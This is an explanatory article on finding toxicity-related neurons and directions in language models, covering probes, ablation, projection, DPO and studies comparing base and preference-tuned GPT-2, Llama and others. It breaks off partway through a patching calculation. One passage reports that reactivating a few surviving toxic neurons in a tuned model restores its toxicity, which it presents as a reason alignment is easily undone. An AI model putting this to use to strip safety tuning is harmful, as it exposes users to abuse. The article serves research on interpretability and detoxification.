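# Finding and removing toxicity-related dimensions in base and aligned language models

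## What is a toxicity-related dimension, and how is one removed?

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in large collections of web text, which include insults, slurs and obscenities. They can therefore produce similar abuse, sometimes after an innocent prompt. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers and transforms it through layers of arithmetic. A toxicity-related dimension is any part of that arithmetic whose activity correlates with toxic output. It can be a single artificial neuron, a direction in the space of the model's internal states, a set of several directions, or a feature that a second network has learned to extract.

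Researchers look for these dimensions partly because, if a few of them account for most of a model's toxic behaviour, a developer could reduce that behaviour by removing them, without retraining the model. They also want to understand how further training can make a model much less toxic, and comparing the same dimensions before and after gives some idea of what the training changed.

### Measuring toxicity, and measuring damage

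Most of this work uses the same set of test prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web pages and cut each in half. Because toxic sentences are rare, they drew equally from four bands of toxicity. The model is given the first half as the prompt and continues it, and a classifier, Perspective API, scores the continuation. This commercial tool defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones.

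Gehman and colleagues also found 1,225 prompts that led all five of the unmodified models they tested to produce highly toxic text. Later studies use this "challenge" subset as a stress test, usually in a version with 1,199 prompts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) scores the continuations with Perspective, while *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) uses the same prompts with Detoxify, an openly available classifier. Such classifiers make mistakes and rely heavily on swearwords. Some studies report the highest score among 25 continuations, some the share of scores above 0.5, and some the score itself, so 0.45 in one paper and 45% in another may not measure the same thing.

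A model that produced only blank spaces would score beautifully on all of this, so the studies add checks for damage. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes. Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 21.7 for GPT-2 medium on a set of Wikipedia articles, which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among 22 tokens. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity instead (3.08 for the same model), which makes large increases look small.

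The second check is an F1 score, which measures the token overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's tokens that occur in the real continuation) and recall (the share of the real continuation's tokens that occur in the model's). GPT-2 medium scores only 0.193 because a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways, so the relevant result is whether the score falls after an intervention. Neither check would show whether a model had become evasive or lost the ability to discuss abuse.

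### The residual stream and the neurons that write to it

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes it as the shared representation that a model's modules read from and write to. In GPT-2 medium, the vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers.

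Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. The MLP is where most of the search for toxic components has gone on, because its output splits neatly into pieces. If x is the residual stream as it enters the block, then, leaving out constant terms,

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

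Each i is one neuron. Its key vector kᵢ acts as a pattern detector because the dot product kᵢ · x is large when the stream points in the key's direction. The fixed nonlinear function σ leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and maps negative ones to zero or near zero. Its output, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The model multiplies the value vector vᵢ, which is the same for every input, by mᵢ and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, so each MLP makes 4,096 such additions.

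Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral use a gated version, which multiplies σ(kᵢ · x) by a second dot product, so mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)(wᵢ · x). As Yang and colleagues point out, the output is still a sum of fixed value vectors with input-dependent weights, so the same analysis applies.

What does a value vector do to the text? At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final stream by a vocabulary matrix E, which has one row per token, and gets a score for every token it could write next. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the same matrix to individual value vectors. Because the stream is a sum, adding mᵢvᵢ to it multiplies the unnormalised probability of a token w by

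exp( mᵢ (e_w · vᵢ) )

where e_w is that token's row of E. The factor e_w · vᵢ does not depend on the input, so computing E vᵢ once ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the neuron promotes each token. One value vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its ranking. Lee and colleagues found one in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium whose top tokens are obscenities, together with "garbage" and "trash".

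The method is informative but has clear limits. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for shared themes in the top 30 tokens of sampled value vectors. In GPT-2, the students could assign 37% of those tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The students had no context, and the researchers think 37% is an underestimate. The token ranking also captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, and later layers may transform what the neuron adds.

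Geva and colleagues used the token rankings to pick ten value vectors, about 0.01% of the total, with "safe" and "thank" among their top tokens. They then fixed the vectors' activations at a high value. The share of toxic continuations on the challenge prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. This method added polite material rather than removing toxic material, but it showed that a few neurons can change the measured toxicity of a whole model.

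### Neurons, directions, subspaces and learned features

The word "dimension" covers several different objects, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another.

A neuron is a single unit of an MLP, with its own key, activation and value vector. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain why individual neurons might be meaningful. In a network with no nonlinear step, one can rotate the internal coordinates, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get exactly the same output, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to be meaningful. The function σ breaks that symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

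A direction is a vector w in the residual stream. It need not coincide with any neuron, and an internal state has more or less of it according to the dot product w · x. The usual way to find a toxic direction is to train a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal state for a comment and predicts whether people labelled the comment toxic:

P(toxic) = σ(w · x̄ + b)

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, x̄ is the last-layer stream averaged over the comment's tokens, and b is a constant. Lee and colleagues trained such a probe on 561,808 labelled comments and reached 94% accuracy. High accuracy shows that the stream contains the information, but not whether the model uses that direction when it writes, so Lee's and Yang's teams each changed the stream along w and measured the output. The probe is also the basis of a common criterion for toxic neurons, which counts a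 neuron as toxic if its value vector has a high cosine similarity to w, meaning that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

A toxic subspace is the span of several directions. Lee and colleagues stacked 128 toxic value vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes along which a set of vectors extends. Yang and colleagues repeated this on GPT-2 medium and found that the first axis corresponds to strong curse words, the second to milder insults and the third to sexual terms. They also found that about 75% of the model's value vectors point towards toxicity on at least one of these axes and away from it on at least one other. A neuron can therefore promote sexual terms while discouraging insults, but a single probe direction measures both effects with one number.

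A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction that a second network has learned. Researchers train this network to rebuild the model's internal state as a sum

x ≈ b + Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

with a large stock of directions dⱼ, of which only a few may have a non-zero strength fⱼ on any one input. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes an early application that extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. No one tells the autoencoder to look for toxicity. A researcher has to go through the features afterwards and find the ones that respond to it.

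These extra methods exist because individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied this in very small networks, including one that had to store five features in two dimensions. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 31% of its neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees). This interference is tolerable when features are rare and two neighbours are seldom active together. But the neurons, which are the coordinate axes here, can line up with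 at most a couple of the five directions, so each neuron carries parts of several features.

Silencing a neuron that promotes insults may also silence whatever else it represents. It is less certain how much superposition contributes to this in any given case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that observing neurons with mixed meanings is not enough to establish superposition, and that autoencoder-style methods can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

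### The interventions

Some interventions change a neuron's activation and leave its key and value vectors alone. Zeroing, the simplest form of ablation, sets mᵢ to 0, so that the neuron's contribution mᵢvᵢ disappears. A variant sets mᵢ to its average over some body of text, on the ground that zero may itself be an unusual value. Damping keeps part of the activation:

mᵢ → (1 − α) mᵢ, with α between 0 and 1

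Activation patching replaces mᵢ with the same neuron's value from another run or another model. Yang and colleagues use it to measure how much of a training method's effect passes through particular neurons. In the model from before that training, they set the chosen neurons to their average activations in the trained model and measure how far toxicity falls. Because patching requires a model that has already been trained, it is useful for measuring causes but of little use for repairing a model.

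Other interventions act on the residual stream directly. Subtraction removes a fixed amount of a toxic direction w:

x → x − αw

Projection removes however much of the direction is there. With w scaled to length 1,

x → x − (w · x) w

and for a subspace whose perpendicular unit axes form the columns of a matrix U, x → x − UUᵀx. To remove a sparse autoencoder feature, one subtracts its own contribution, fⱼ(x)dⱼ.

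An invented model with a two-number residual stream makes the differences visible. Let its vocabulary have two tokens: an insult with row (1, 0) in the vocabulary matrix, and "neighbour" with row (0, 1). The first coordinate of the stream is then the insult's score, and the toxic direction is w = (1, 0). Suppose the stream enters the last MLP as x = (1, 1), and σ simply turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP has two neurons:

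- Neuron 1 has key (1, 1) and value vector (1, 0.5). Its activation is 1 + 1 = 2, and it writes (2, 1).
- Neuron 2 has key (−1, 2) and value vector (0, 1). Its activation is −1 + 2 = 1, and it writes (0, 1).

The outgoing stream is (1, 1) + (2, 1) + (0, 1) = (3, 3), so the two tokens are equally likely. Neuron 1 is a toxic neuron by any reasonable criterion, since it promotes the insult twice as strongly as the harmless word, but it does promote both.

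| Intervention | Setting | Stream afterwards | Chance of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (3, 3) | 50% |
| Zero neuron 1 | m₁ = 0 | (1, 2) | 27% |
| Damp neuron 1 | α = 0.5, so m₁ = 1 | (2, 2.5) | 38% |
| Patch neuron 1 | m₁ = 0.5, from a tuned model | (1.5, 2.25) | 32% |
| Subtract w | α = 2 | (1, 3) | 12% |
| Subtract w | α = 5 | (−2, 3) | 0.7% |
| Project out w | | (0, 3) | 5% |

Zeroing the neuron leaves some toxicity behind, because the stream already contained some before this layer, and it lowers the harmless word's score by a point. Subtraction with α = 5 gives the lowest chance of an insult, but only because it overshoots zero and pushes the toxic coordinate to −2, a state that ordinary text may never produce. Overshooting is a worse problem on harmless input. A stream of (0.5, 3) has hardly any toxicity to remove, but subtracting 2 still moves it to (−1.5, 3). Projection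 moves the same stream to (0, 3), and applying it again changes nothing.

In real models, heavy subtraction lowers toxicity but raises perplexity. When Yang and colleagues subtracted their probe direction from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 2, the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.335, and log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 2.72. At a strength of 3, toxicity fell to 0.267 and log perplexity rose to 3.53. In ordinary perplexity, this is a rise from about 7 without subtraction to 15 at a strength of 2 and 34 at a strength of 3.

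Projection can't overshoot along the direction the researcher found, but that direction may not be the right one. Suppose the probe in the invented model had come out tilted, as w = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting w out of (3, 3) gives (−0.36, 0.48). This moves the true toxic coordinate slightly past zero and removes most of the harmless content, and the chance of an insult is 30% instead of 5%. Zero is also not necessarily neutral. If polite text normally sits at −1 along the toxic direction, projection moves it towards toxicity.

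Zeroing or damping a neuron can also increase toxicity. Many models use a smooth σ that lets inactive neurons keep a small negative activation, and Yang and colleagues found that 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative activation on average. A neuron with a toxic value vector and a negative activation pushes the stream away from toxicity. Zeroing the activation removes that push and damping weakens it, so a researcher who wants less toxicity should make the activation more negative.

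### Direct preference optimisation

The methods above involve no further training, which is the usual way to make a model less toxic. A base model has only been trained to predict text, while an aligned model has also been trained on instructions or on people's preferences between possible answers. Much of the research on toxic neurons concerns one method of training on preferences, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

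DPO replaced a two-stage procedure. In the older approach, developers first fitted a separate reward model to human choices and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's outputs score well on it. They also charged a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy is the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that penalised problem. If r(x, y) is the reward for answering prompt x with text y, the best possible model π is the reference model π₀ with its probabilities reweighted:

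π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt it cancels. A standard model of choice sets the probability that people prefer y₊ to y₋ at σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), with σ again the logistic function. Putting the two together gives the DPO loss for one pair:

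L = −log σ( β log( π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ) )

Training raises the probability of the preferred text, y₊, and lowers that of the rejected text, y₋, each relative to its probability under the reference model. In the toxicity studies, y₊ is a harmless continuation of a prompt and y₋ is a toxic one. No separate reward model is needed.

At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. With β = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues use, doubling the probability of the harmless text and halving that of the toxic text lowers the loss to 0.626. The worse the model currently orders a pair, the larger the update, so pairs it already separates well have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text can degenerate.

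The reference model replaces the explicit penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the loss. The constraint is fairly soft because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. The loss can fall even while the harmless text becomes less likely, provided the toxic text's log probability falls by more. The loss also has no term for any neuron, direction or layer, so a model could reach the same loss by erasing its toxic value vectors, by no longer activating them, or by adding something elsewhere in the residual stream that cancels them out.

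## Which neurons promote toxic text, and does preference tuning remove them?

In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied which of these routes a real model takes. They searched GPT-2 medium for neurons that promote toxic text, trained the model with DPO until it wrote much less toxic text, and compared weights and activations before and after. They concluded that the toxic value vectors survive almost unchanged, and that the neurons fire less because many tiny changes in earlier layers push the residual stream away from the inputs that trigger them. Much of the later research builds on this account or disputes it, and some of the original experiments support it much better than others.

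### From a probe to a list of neurons

The search starts from the linear probe w. Lee and colleagues trained it on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit that also makes Perspective. They held back a tenth of the comments and measured the 94% accuracy on those. They describe w as an aggregate of all the signals in the model that help classify a text as toxic. That seems right, but the model itself may never combine those signals into one direction.

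They then compared w with the value vector of every MLP neuron:

cos(vᵢ, w) = (vᵢ · w) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

GPT-2 medium has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 such neurons. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 with the highest cosine, about 0.13% of the total, and report that other cut-offs gave similar results.

The formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, so a short value vector that points exactly along w ranks above a long one that points only roughly the same way, even if the long one adds more toxicity to the stream whenever it fires. It also leaves out the activation mᵢ, so a neuron can top the ranking without ever firing. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations of the 100 top-ranked neurons in GPT-2 medium over the challenge prompts and found most of them slightly negative, both before and after DPO. So even in the base model, most of these "toxic neurons" pushed very weakly against toxicity on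 average.

The top-ranked vectors look convincing, judging by the words they promote. Besides neuron 770 in layer 19, which promotes obscenities, Lee and colleagues list one in layer 18 with "idiots", "whining" and "smug" among its top words, one in layer 16 with "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and one in layer 12 with "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Another in layer 19 promotes sexual terms. Several of these words could appear in a newspaper editorial. Silencing the neurons in layers 12 and 16 might well reduce the model's ability to express ordinary moral criticism, and Wikipedia text is a poor test for that kind of damage.

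Lee and colleagues tried to sort out this variety with a singular value decomposition of the 128 value vectors. They found obscenities and insults on the first axis and mostly sexual vocabulary on the next two, with a gendered slant that they attribute to the data and the model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the decomposition, mild insults had their own axis, so the particular axes evidently depend on the run, although toxicity had several components both times. The first axis resembles the probe, which is unsurprising because Lee and colleagues chose every vector for its similarity to the probe. Later researchers have nonetheless used such subspaces to edit a model's weights.

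The seven neurons that Lee and colleagues list are in layers 12 to 19 of 24. Their method may partly explain the absence of earlier neurons, because they trained the probe on the last layer's residual stream, and later layers can transform an early neuron's output before it reaches the probe. Yang and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own measurements, in which toxicity falls most in the later layers.

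In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) used a different method and found toxicity in different places. They ran 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts through five models with one to three billion parameters, and scored each layer by the total absolute difference in its average activations between the two sets. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest differences were in MLP layers 1 to 5. Their other method, which compares gradients, identified early layers in TinyLlama and layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. They concluded that toxicity is hard to pinpoint because its location varies between architectures.

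These results don't contradict the cosine ranking, which is based on what a neuron writes. A large activation difference means that a layer responds differently to toxic input, and an early layer could show one simply because toxic prompts contain different words.

### Subtracting the vectors at the last layer

To test whether the vectors affect the output, Lee and colleagues subtracted them one at a time from the last layer's residual stream as the model generated text. They adjusted the subtraction strength α until perplexity was about as high as after DPO, to compare the methods at similar levels of damage. The ICML version of the paper adds a second model, Llama 2 7B.

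| Intervention | GPT-2 toxicity | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 F1 | Llama 2 toxicity | Llama 2 perplexity | Llama 2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 | 0.359 | 6.10 | 0.227 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 | 0.256 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Subtract the first singular vector | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 6.50 | 0.225 |
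| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 | 0.138 | 6.59 | 0.194 |

On GPT-2, subtracting the probe direction achieves 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, compared with 76% for the first singular vector and 60% for the single value vector. On Llama 2, the single value vector does best, at 85%, and the probe direction achieves 47%. So the direction that best classifies toxic comments is not always the best one to subtract.

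The GPT-2 result also holds when toxicity is graded with Detoxify. Yang and colleagues measured scores of 0.545 for the base model, 0.310 with the probe direction subtracted and 0.210 after DPO, so the subtraction achieved 70% of DPO's reduction. Stronger subtraction lowered the score to 0.250 but raised perplexity from about 22 to 28.

It is tempting to read the table as proof that the toxic neurons cause toxic output. But consider how the subtraction changes the score of a token t, where e_t is that token's row of the vocabulary matrix:

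e_t · (x − αw) = e_t · x − α (e_t · w)

The last term depends only on the token, not on the preceding text, so subtracting w here gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed penalty or bonus. GPT-2 normalises the stream just before this multiplication, which scales them all by a common factor that varies by position. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use the same linear relation between the final representation and the token scores to argue for their own method.

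The tokens with the largest e_t · w are obscenities, so the intervention comes close to penalising a list of swearwords. A penalty of 3 divides a word's odds against an unpenalised word by e³, about 20. If a swearword had a probability of 60% and a harmless alternative 10%, the penalty would make the harmless word more than three times as likely as the swearword. The continuations that Lee and colleagues print fit this pattern. The base model's most likely next word after "Holy" is an obscenity. Subtracting the layer-19 value vector changes it to "Cow", and "You are such a piece of" then continues with "work". A developer could set similar penalties from a word list, without looking inside the model.

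The experiment also doesn't test the neuron whose value vector it uses, because it subtracts the same amount of that vector at every token, whether or not the neuron fired there, and does so several layers after the neuron's own. Zeroing the neuron's activation in layer 19 would test its causal role. The table has no comparison with a random direction at matched perplexity, which would show how much of the fall in toxicity comes from choosing the right vector.

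The experiment does show that a fixed set of word penalties achieves most of DPO's improvement on this benchmark. DPO might produce much of its measured effect in a similar way, by making a small set of words less likely.

Better evidence that the MLPs are involved comes from a test by Lee and colleagues. They took 295 prompts after which GPT-2's next word was one particular swearword, and applied the vocabulary matrix to the residual stream before and after each MLP. This technique, the logit lens, shows which word the model would choose if it stopped at that point. The swearword's average probability rose most at the MLPs. After DPO, it rose far less. The result locates the word's promotion in the MLPs, where Lee and colleagues were looking, but doesn't identify individual neurons.

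### Training GPT-2 against its own toxic text

The way Lee and colleagues made their training pairs affects how one should read the results. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles as prompts. For the preferred continuation, they let GPT-2 write normally, always choosing the most likely next token. For the rejected continuation, they used an existing method called PPLM (plug and play language models), which steers a model with a small classifier. It rests on the relation

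p(y | a) ∝ p(y) p(a | y)

where y is a text and a is the attribute wanted, in this case toxicity. The language model supplies p(y) and the classifier supplies p(a | y). During writing, PPLM computes how the model's activations would have to change for the classifier to find the text more toxic, and shifts them that way. Lee and colleagues used their own probe w as the classifier, and produced 24,576 pairs.

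The preferred text is therefore what the model would have written anyway, so the model learns no new style from DPO here. The useful part of the training signal mostly lowers the probability of the toxic continuation.

The same probe identifies the toxic neurons, supplies a direction for the subtraction experiment, and shapes the toxic text that DPO trains against. Given that data, one would roughly expect DPO to suppress neurons whose value vectors resemble w, and the training would include little abuse of the kinds the probe misses. Training on different pairs might have affected different neurons. The issue extends beyond one paper because Lee, Bai and colleagues released their data and models in *dpo toxic* (2024), and both Yang's and Mohammadi Sepahvand's teams trained on the same pairs.

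Training converged after about 6,700 pairs, just over a quarter of the total. Toxicity had fallen to 0.208, but the weights, including the keys and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had barely changed. Every parameter, whether in the token embeddings, the attention heads or the MLPs, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The average norm of the difference was below 0.00001, except in the vocabulary matrix, where it was below 0.001.

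A cosine of 0.99 still allows a vector to shift sideways by about 14% of its length, so the norm difference is the stronger evidence. Preference tuning therefore did not delete or rewrite the toxic neurons, at least in this model and this training run.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights changed so little because the pull towards the reference model keeps each one close to its starting point. They contrast this with earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning, without such a pull, produced concentrated changes in late layers.

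Another possible reason the weights changed so little is that the run was short and the steps were small. With four pairs per batch, 6,700 pairs amount to about 1,700 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The optimiser, RMSprop, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. Even if every update had pushed a weight in the same direction, it would have moved by only about 0.0017. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and still found a cosine of 0.99 for the value vectors, which counts against this explanation. But they also added a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

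The activations did change. Lee and colleagues had the model generate 20 tokens after each of the 1,199 challenge prompts and averaged the activations of the toxic neurons. All five neurons they plot fire less after DPO. Part of this drop could be an effect of cleaner text rather than its cause. After the first few tokens, the tuned model's input includes its own cleaner output, which gives a neuron that responds to insults less to respond to. This objection applies less to the logit-lens comparison, which concerns the first word after the prompt.

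### How tiny shifts could add up to an offset

If the toxic neurons' own weights hardly change, something must change in what reaches them. Lee and colleagues define a neuron's activation region as the set of stream vectors x for which σ(k · x) is positive, where k is the neuron's key. Leaving out constant terms, this is half of the whole space, on one side of a flat boundary. They then define the offset as the difference between the two models' streams just before the neuron's MLP:

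δ = x_DPO − x_base

Since k is nearly the same in both models, the neuron's input after training is

k · x_DPO ≈ k · x_base + k · δ

If k · δ is negative and large enough, the stream leaves the activation region and the neuron stops firing. Lee and colleagues plotted streams at layer 19 for the same prompts before and after DPO. After DPO, the points move in a consistent direction, and fewer of them activate the obscenity neuron. Layers 12, 13 and 18, which contain the next three neurons in the ranking, show a similar shift. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic regions.

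The stream at layer 19 is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. Suppose DPO changes the value vector of an earlier neuron from vᵢ to vᵢ + εᵢ while its activation mᵢ stays about the same. What the neuron writes changes by mᵢεᵢ. Adding this up over the earlier MLPs, and ignoring changes in the attention heads and the keys, gives

δ ≈ Σ mᵢ εᵢ

Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most of the εᵢ pointed in the opposite direction to δ, increasingly so in the layers just before layer 19.

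The explanation lies in GPT-2's activation function, GELU:

GELU(z) = z Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For an input of 2 the result is 1.95, nearly the input itself. For an input of −1 it is −0.16, and it never falls below about −0.17. An inactive neuron therefore still multiplies its value vector by a small negative number. If the value vector has shifted against δ, multiplying that shift by a negative activation turns it round, and the neuron's contribution moves along δ after all. Most neurons in GPT-2 are inactive most of the time, so most of the shifts get turned round in this way.

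This sign pattern follows from how gradient descent works. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream. Moving the stream along −g lowers the loss. Because the neuron adds mᵢvᵢ to the stream, the gradient with respect to its value vector is mᵢg. A plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

εᵢ = −η mᵢ g

and the neuron's output changes by

mᵢ εᵢ = −η mᵢ² g

The squared activation is never negative, so every neuron's contribution moves in the direction that lowers the loss. Value vectors with negative activations do this by moving in the opposite direction from those with positive activations. With plain gradient descent, a neuron with activation −0.05 would contribute only 1/400 as much as one with activation 1. RMSprop evens out the step sizes, which brings the ratio closer to 1/20 and gives the many weakly negative neurons a much bigger share of the total change.

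An example with some invented numbers shows that such small contributions can be enough. If DPO moves each of the 1,024 numbers in a value vector by 0.00001, the whole vector moves by √1024 × 0.00001 = 0.00032. At an activation of −0.05, this changes the neuron's output by only 0.000016. But layers 0 through 18 contain 77,824 neurons. If 60,000 of them change like this and all the changes point in the same direction, the offset has a length of 0.96. Suppose a toxic neuron in layer 19 has a key of length 1 that points directly against the offset. Its input could then fall from 0.5 to −0.46, and its activation from 0.35 to −0.15. The neuron would then very slightly discourage insults instead of promoting them, although no weight has changed by more than 0.00001.

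In a real model, the changes won't align so exactly, and attention heads and keys change too. The example shows that the mechanism is possible, and the plots in the paper show that the shifts and activations have the signs it requires. But Lee and colleagues did not test whether transplanting only the earlier layers' shifts into the base model would reduce toxicity by the same amount.

In the January 2024 version of the paper, Lee and colleagues asked whether training only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, could reproduce DPO's effect, but they left the question for future work. A bias added directly to the residual stream can shift it only by a fixed amount, so success would be good evidence that a roughly constant offset is enough to produce the effect.

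A roughly constant offset is not something that DPO's loss guarantees. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models through their attention layers, also treats DPO as approximately adding one fixed vector to the final hidden state. For a single choice between a preferred token a and a rejected token b, the log-probability gap is

log p(a) − log p(b) = (e_a − e_b) · h

where h is the final hidden state. The most efficient way to widen the gap is to move h along e_a − e_b. A different pair of tokens gives a different direction, and *MetaSteer* notes that the identity alone does not imply a direction common to all examples. Pairs in which the rejected token usually comes from a small group of swearwords are a favourable case, because their directions have a good deal in common. Preference data about, say, honesty or helpfulness might not produce anything so uniform.

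### The toxic neurons in Llama 2, and what their survival means

In Llama 2, Lee and colleagues again found that after DPO, the weights had barely changed and the top toxic neurons fired less. They did not find earlier value vectors shifting against the offset. Llama 2 uses gated neurons, and both factors in the toxic neurons' activations were smaller after DPO. Lee and colleagues describe the gates as turning the toxic vectors off.

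This difference may be smaller than it appears. The backward shifts in GPT-2 depend on most activations being negative. Yang and colleagues found that in three newer gated models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, only about half of the neurons have a negative average activation. If Llama 2 resembles them, then by the same gradient argument about half of its value vectors would move along the offset and half against it, with no clear majority in either direction. And since the toxic neurons' own weights hardly changed, the stream reaching their gates must have changed. An offset could still be what reduces toxicity in Llama 2, although Lee and colleagues' analysis doesn't show that it is.

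The surviving vectors can still promote toxic text. When Lee and colleagues reactivated a few of them in the tuned GPT-2, its toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the base model's 0.453. DPO therefore left the model with most of what it needs to write abuse. Lee and colleagues see this as a mechanistic explanation for why users and attackers can so easily undo alignment.

This result doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing those neurons, because amplifying a few strongly toxic vectors enough might make any model more toxic, including one that had become less toxic for unrelated reasons. The paper also doesn't report the same reactivation on the base model. A similar rise in toxicity there would suggest that the intervention adds toxicity of its own as well as restoring what DPO suppressed.

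*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still cites the idea that DPO bypasses toxic neurons as a sign that alignment can reduce toxic behaviour without fully removing the capability. It also reports poor results from adapting an existing unlearning method to toxicity, so it proposes a training objective that acts on several layers at once.

Whether these neurons survive tuning may depend on the training objective. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used Lee's pairs but trained the model to represent toxic and harmless continuations indistinguishably. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart and updated the model's weights to make it fail, with a separate penalty to keep the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. On GPT-2 small, average toxicity for the toxic half of the pairs was 0.096, compared with 0.151 after DPO. They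 report deep changes concentrated in neurons that encode toxicity, which they did not find with DPO. DPO only rewards a difference in output probabilities, which small changes spread across the network can produce.

Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but did not establish how much of the drop in toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 this causes. Toxicity might have fallen even if the neurons had kept firing as before. Yang and colleagues later found that these neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect.

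## How much of DPO's effect passes through the toxic neurons?

After DPO, a model's toxic neurons fire less and the model writes less abuse. To measure how much of the improvement comes from those neurons, Yang and colleagues applied activation patching to them alone. This achieved between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. They concluded that DPO works mainly through small changes in activation across most of the network. Lee, who had proposed the explanation that this paper revises, is a co-author of the published version (2025).

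The evidence that the toxic neurons are not the main cause of DPO's effect is fairly strong. The new explanation is less certain, because part of it follows from how Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with it.

### Patching only the toxic neurons

The four models are GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, and three newer and larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues trained the base version of each with DPO on the pairs that Lee and colleagues had released, and fitted a separate toxicity probe for each model. In each model, they picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Lee and colleagues had used 128. Yang and colleagues doubled that number to allow for the larger models, although 128 gave similar results.

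For each of these neurons, they averaged the activation in the tuned model over the 1,199 challenge prompts and the 20 tokens generated after each prompt. In the base model, they set the neuron to this average and scored the new continuations with Detoxify. If T is the toxicity score, the neurons' share of DPO's effect is

share = (T_base − T_patched) / (T_base − T_DPO)

For GPT-2 medium, this gives

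(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 23.9%

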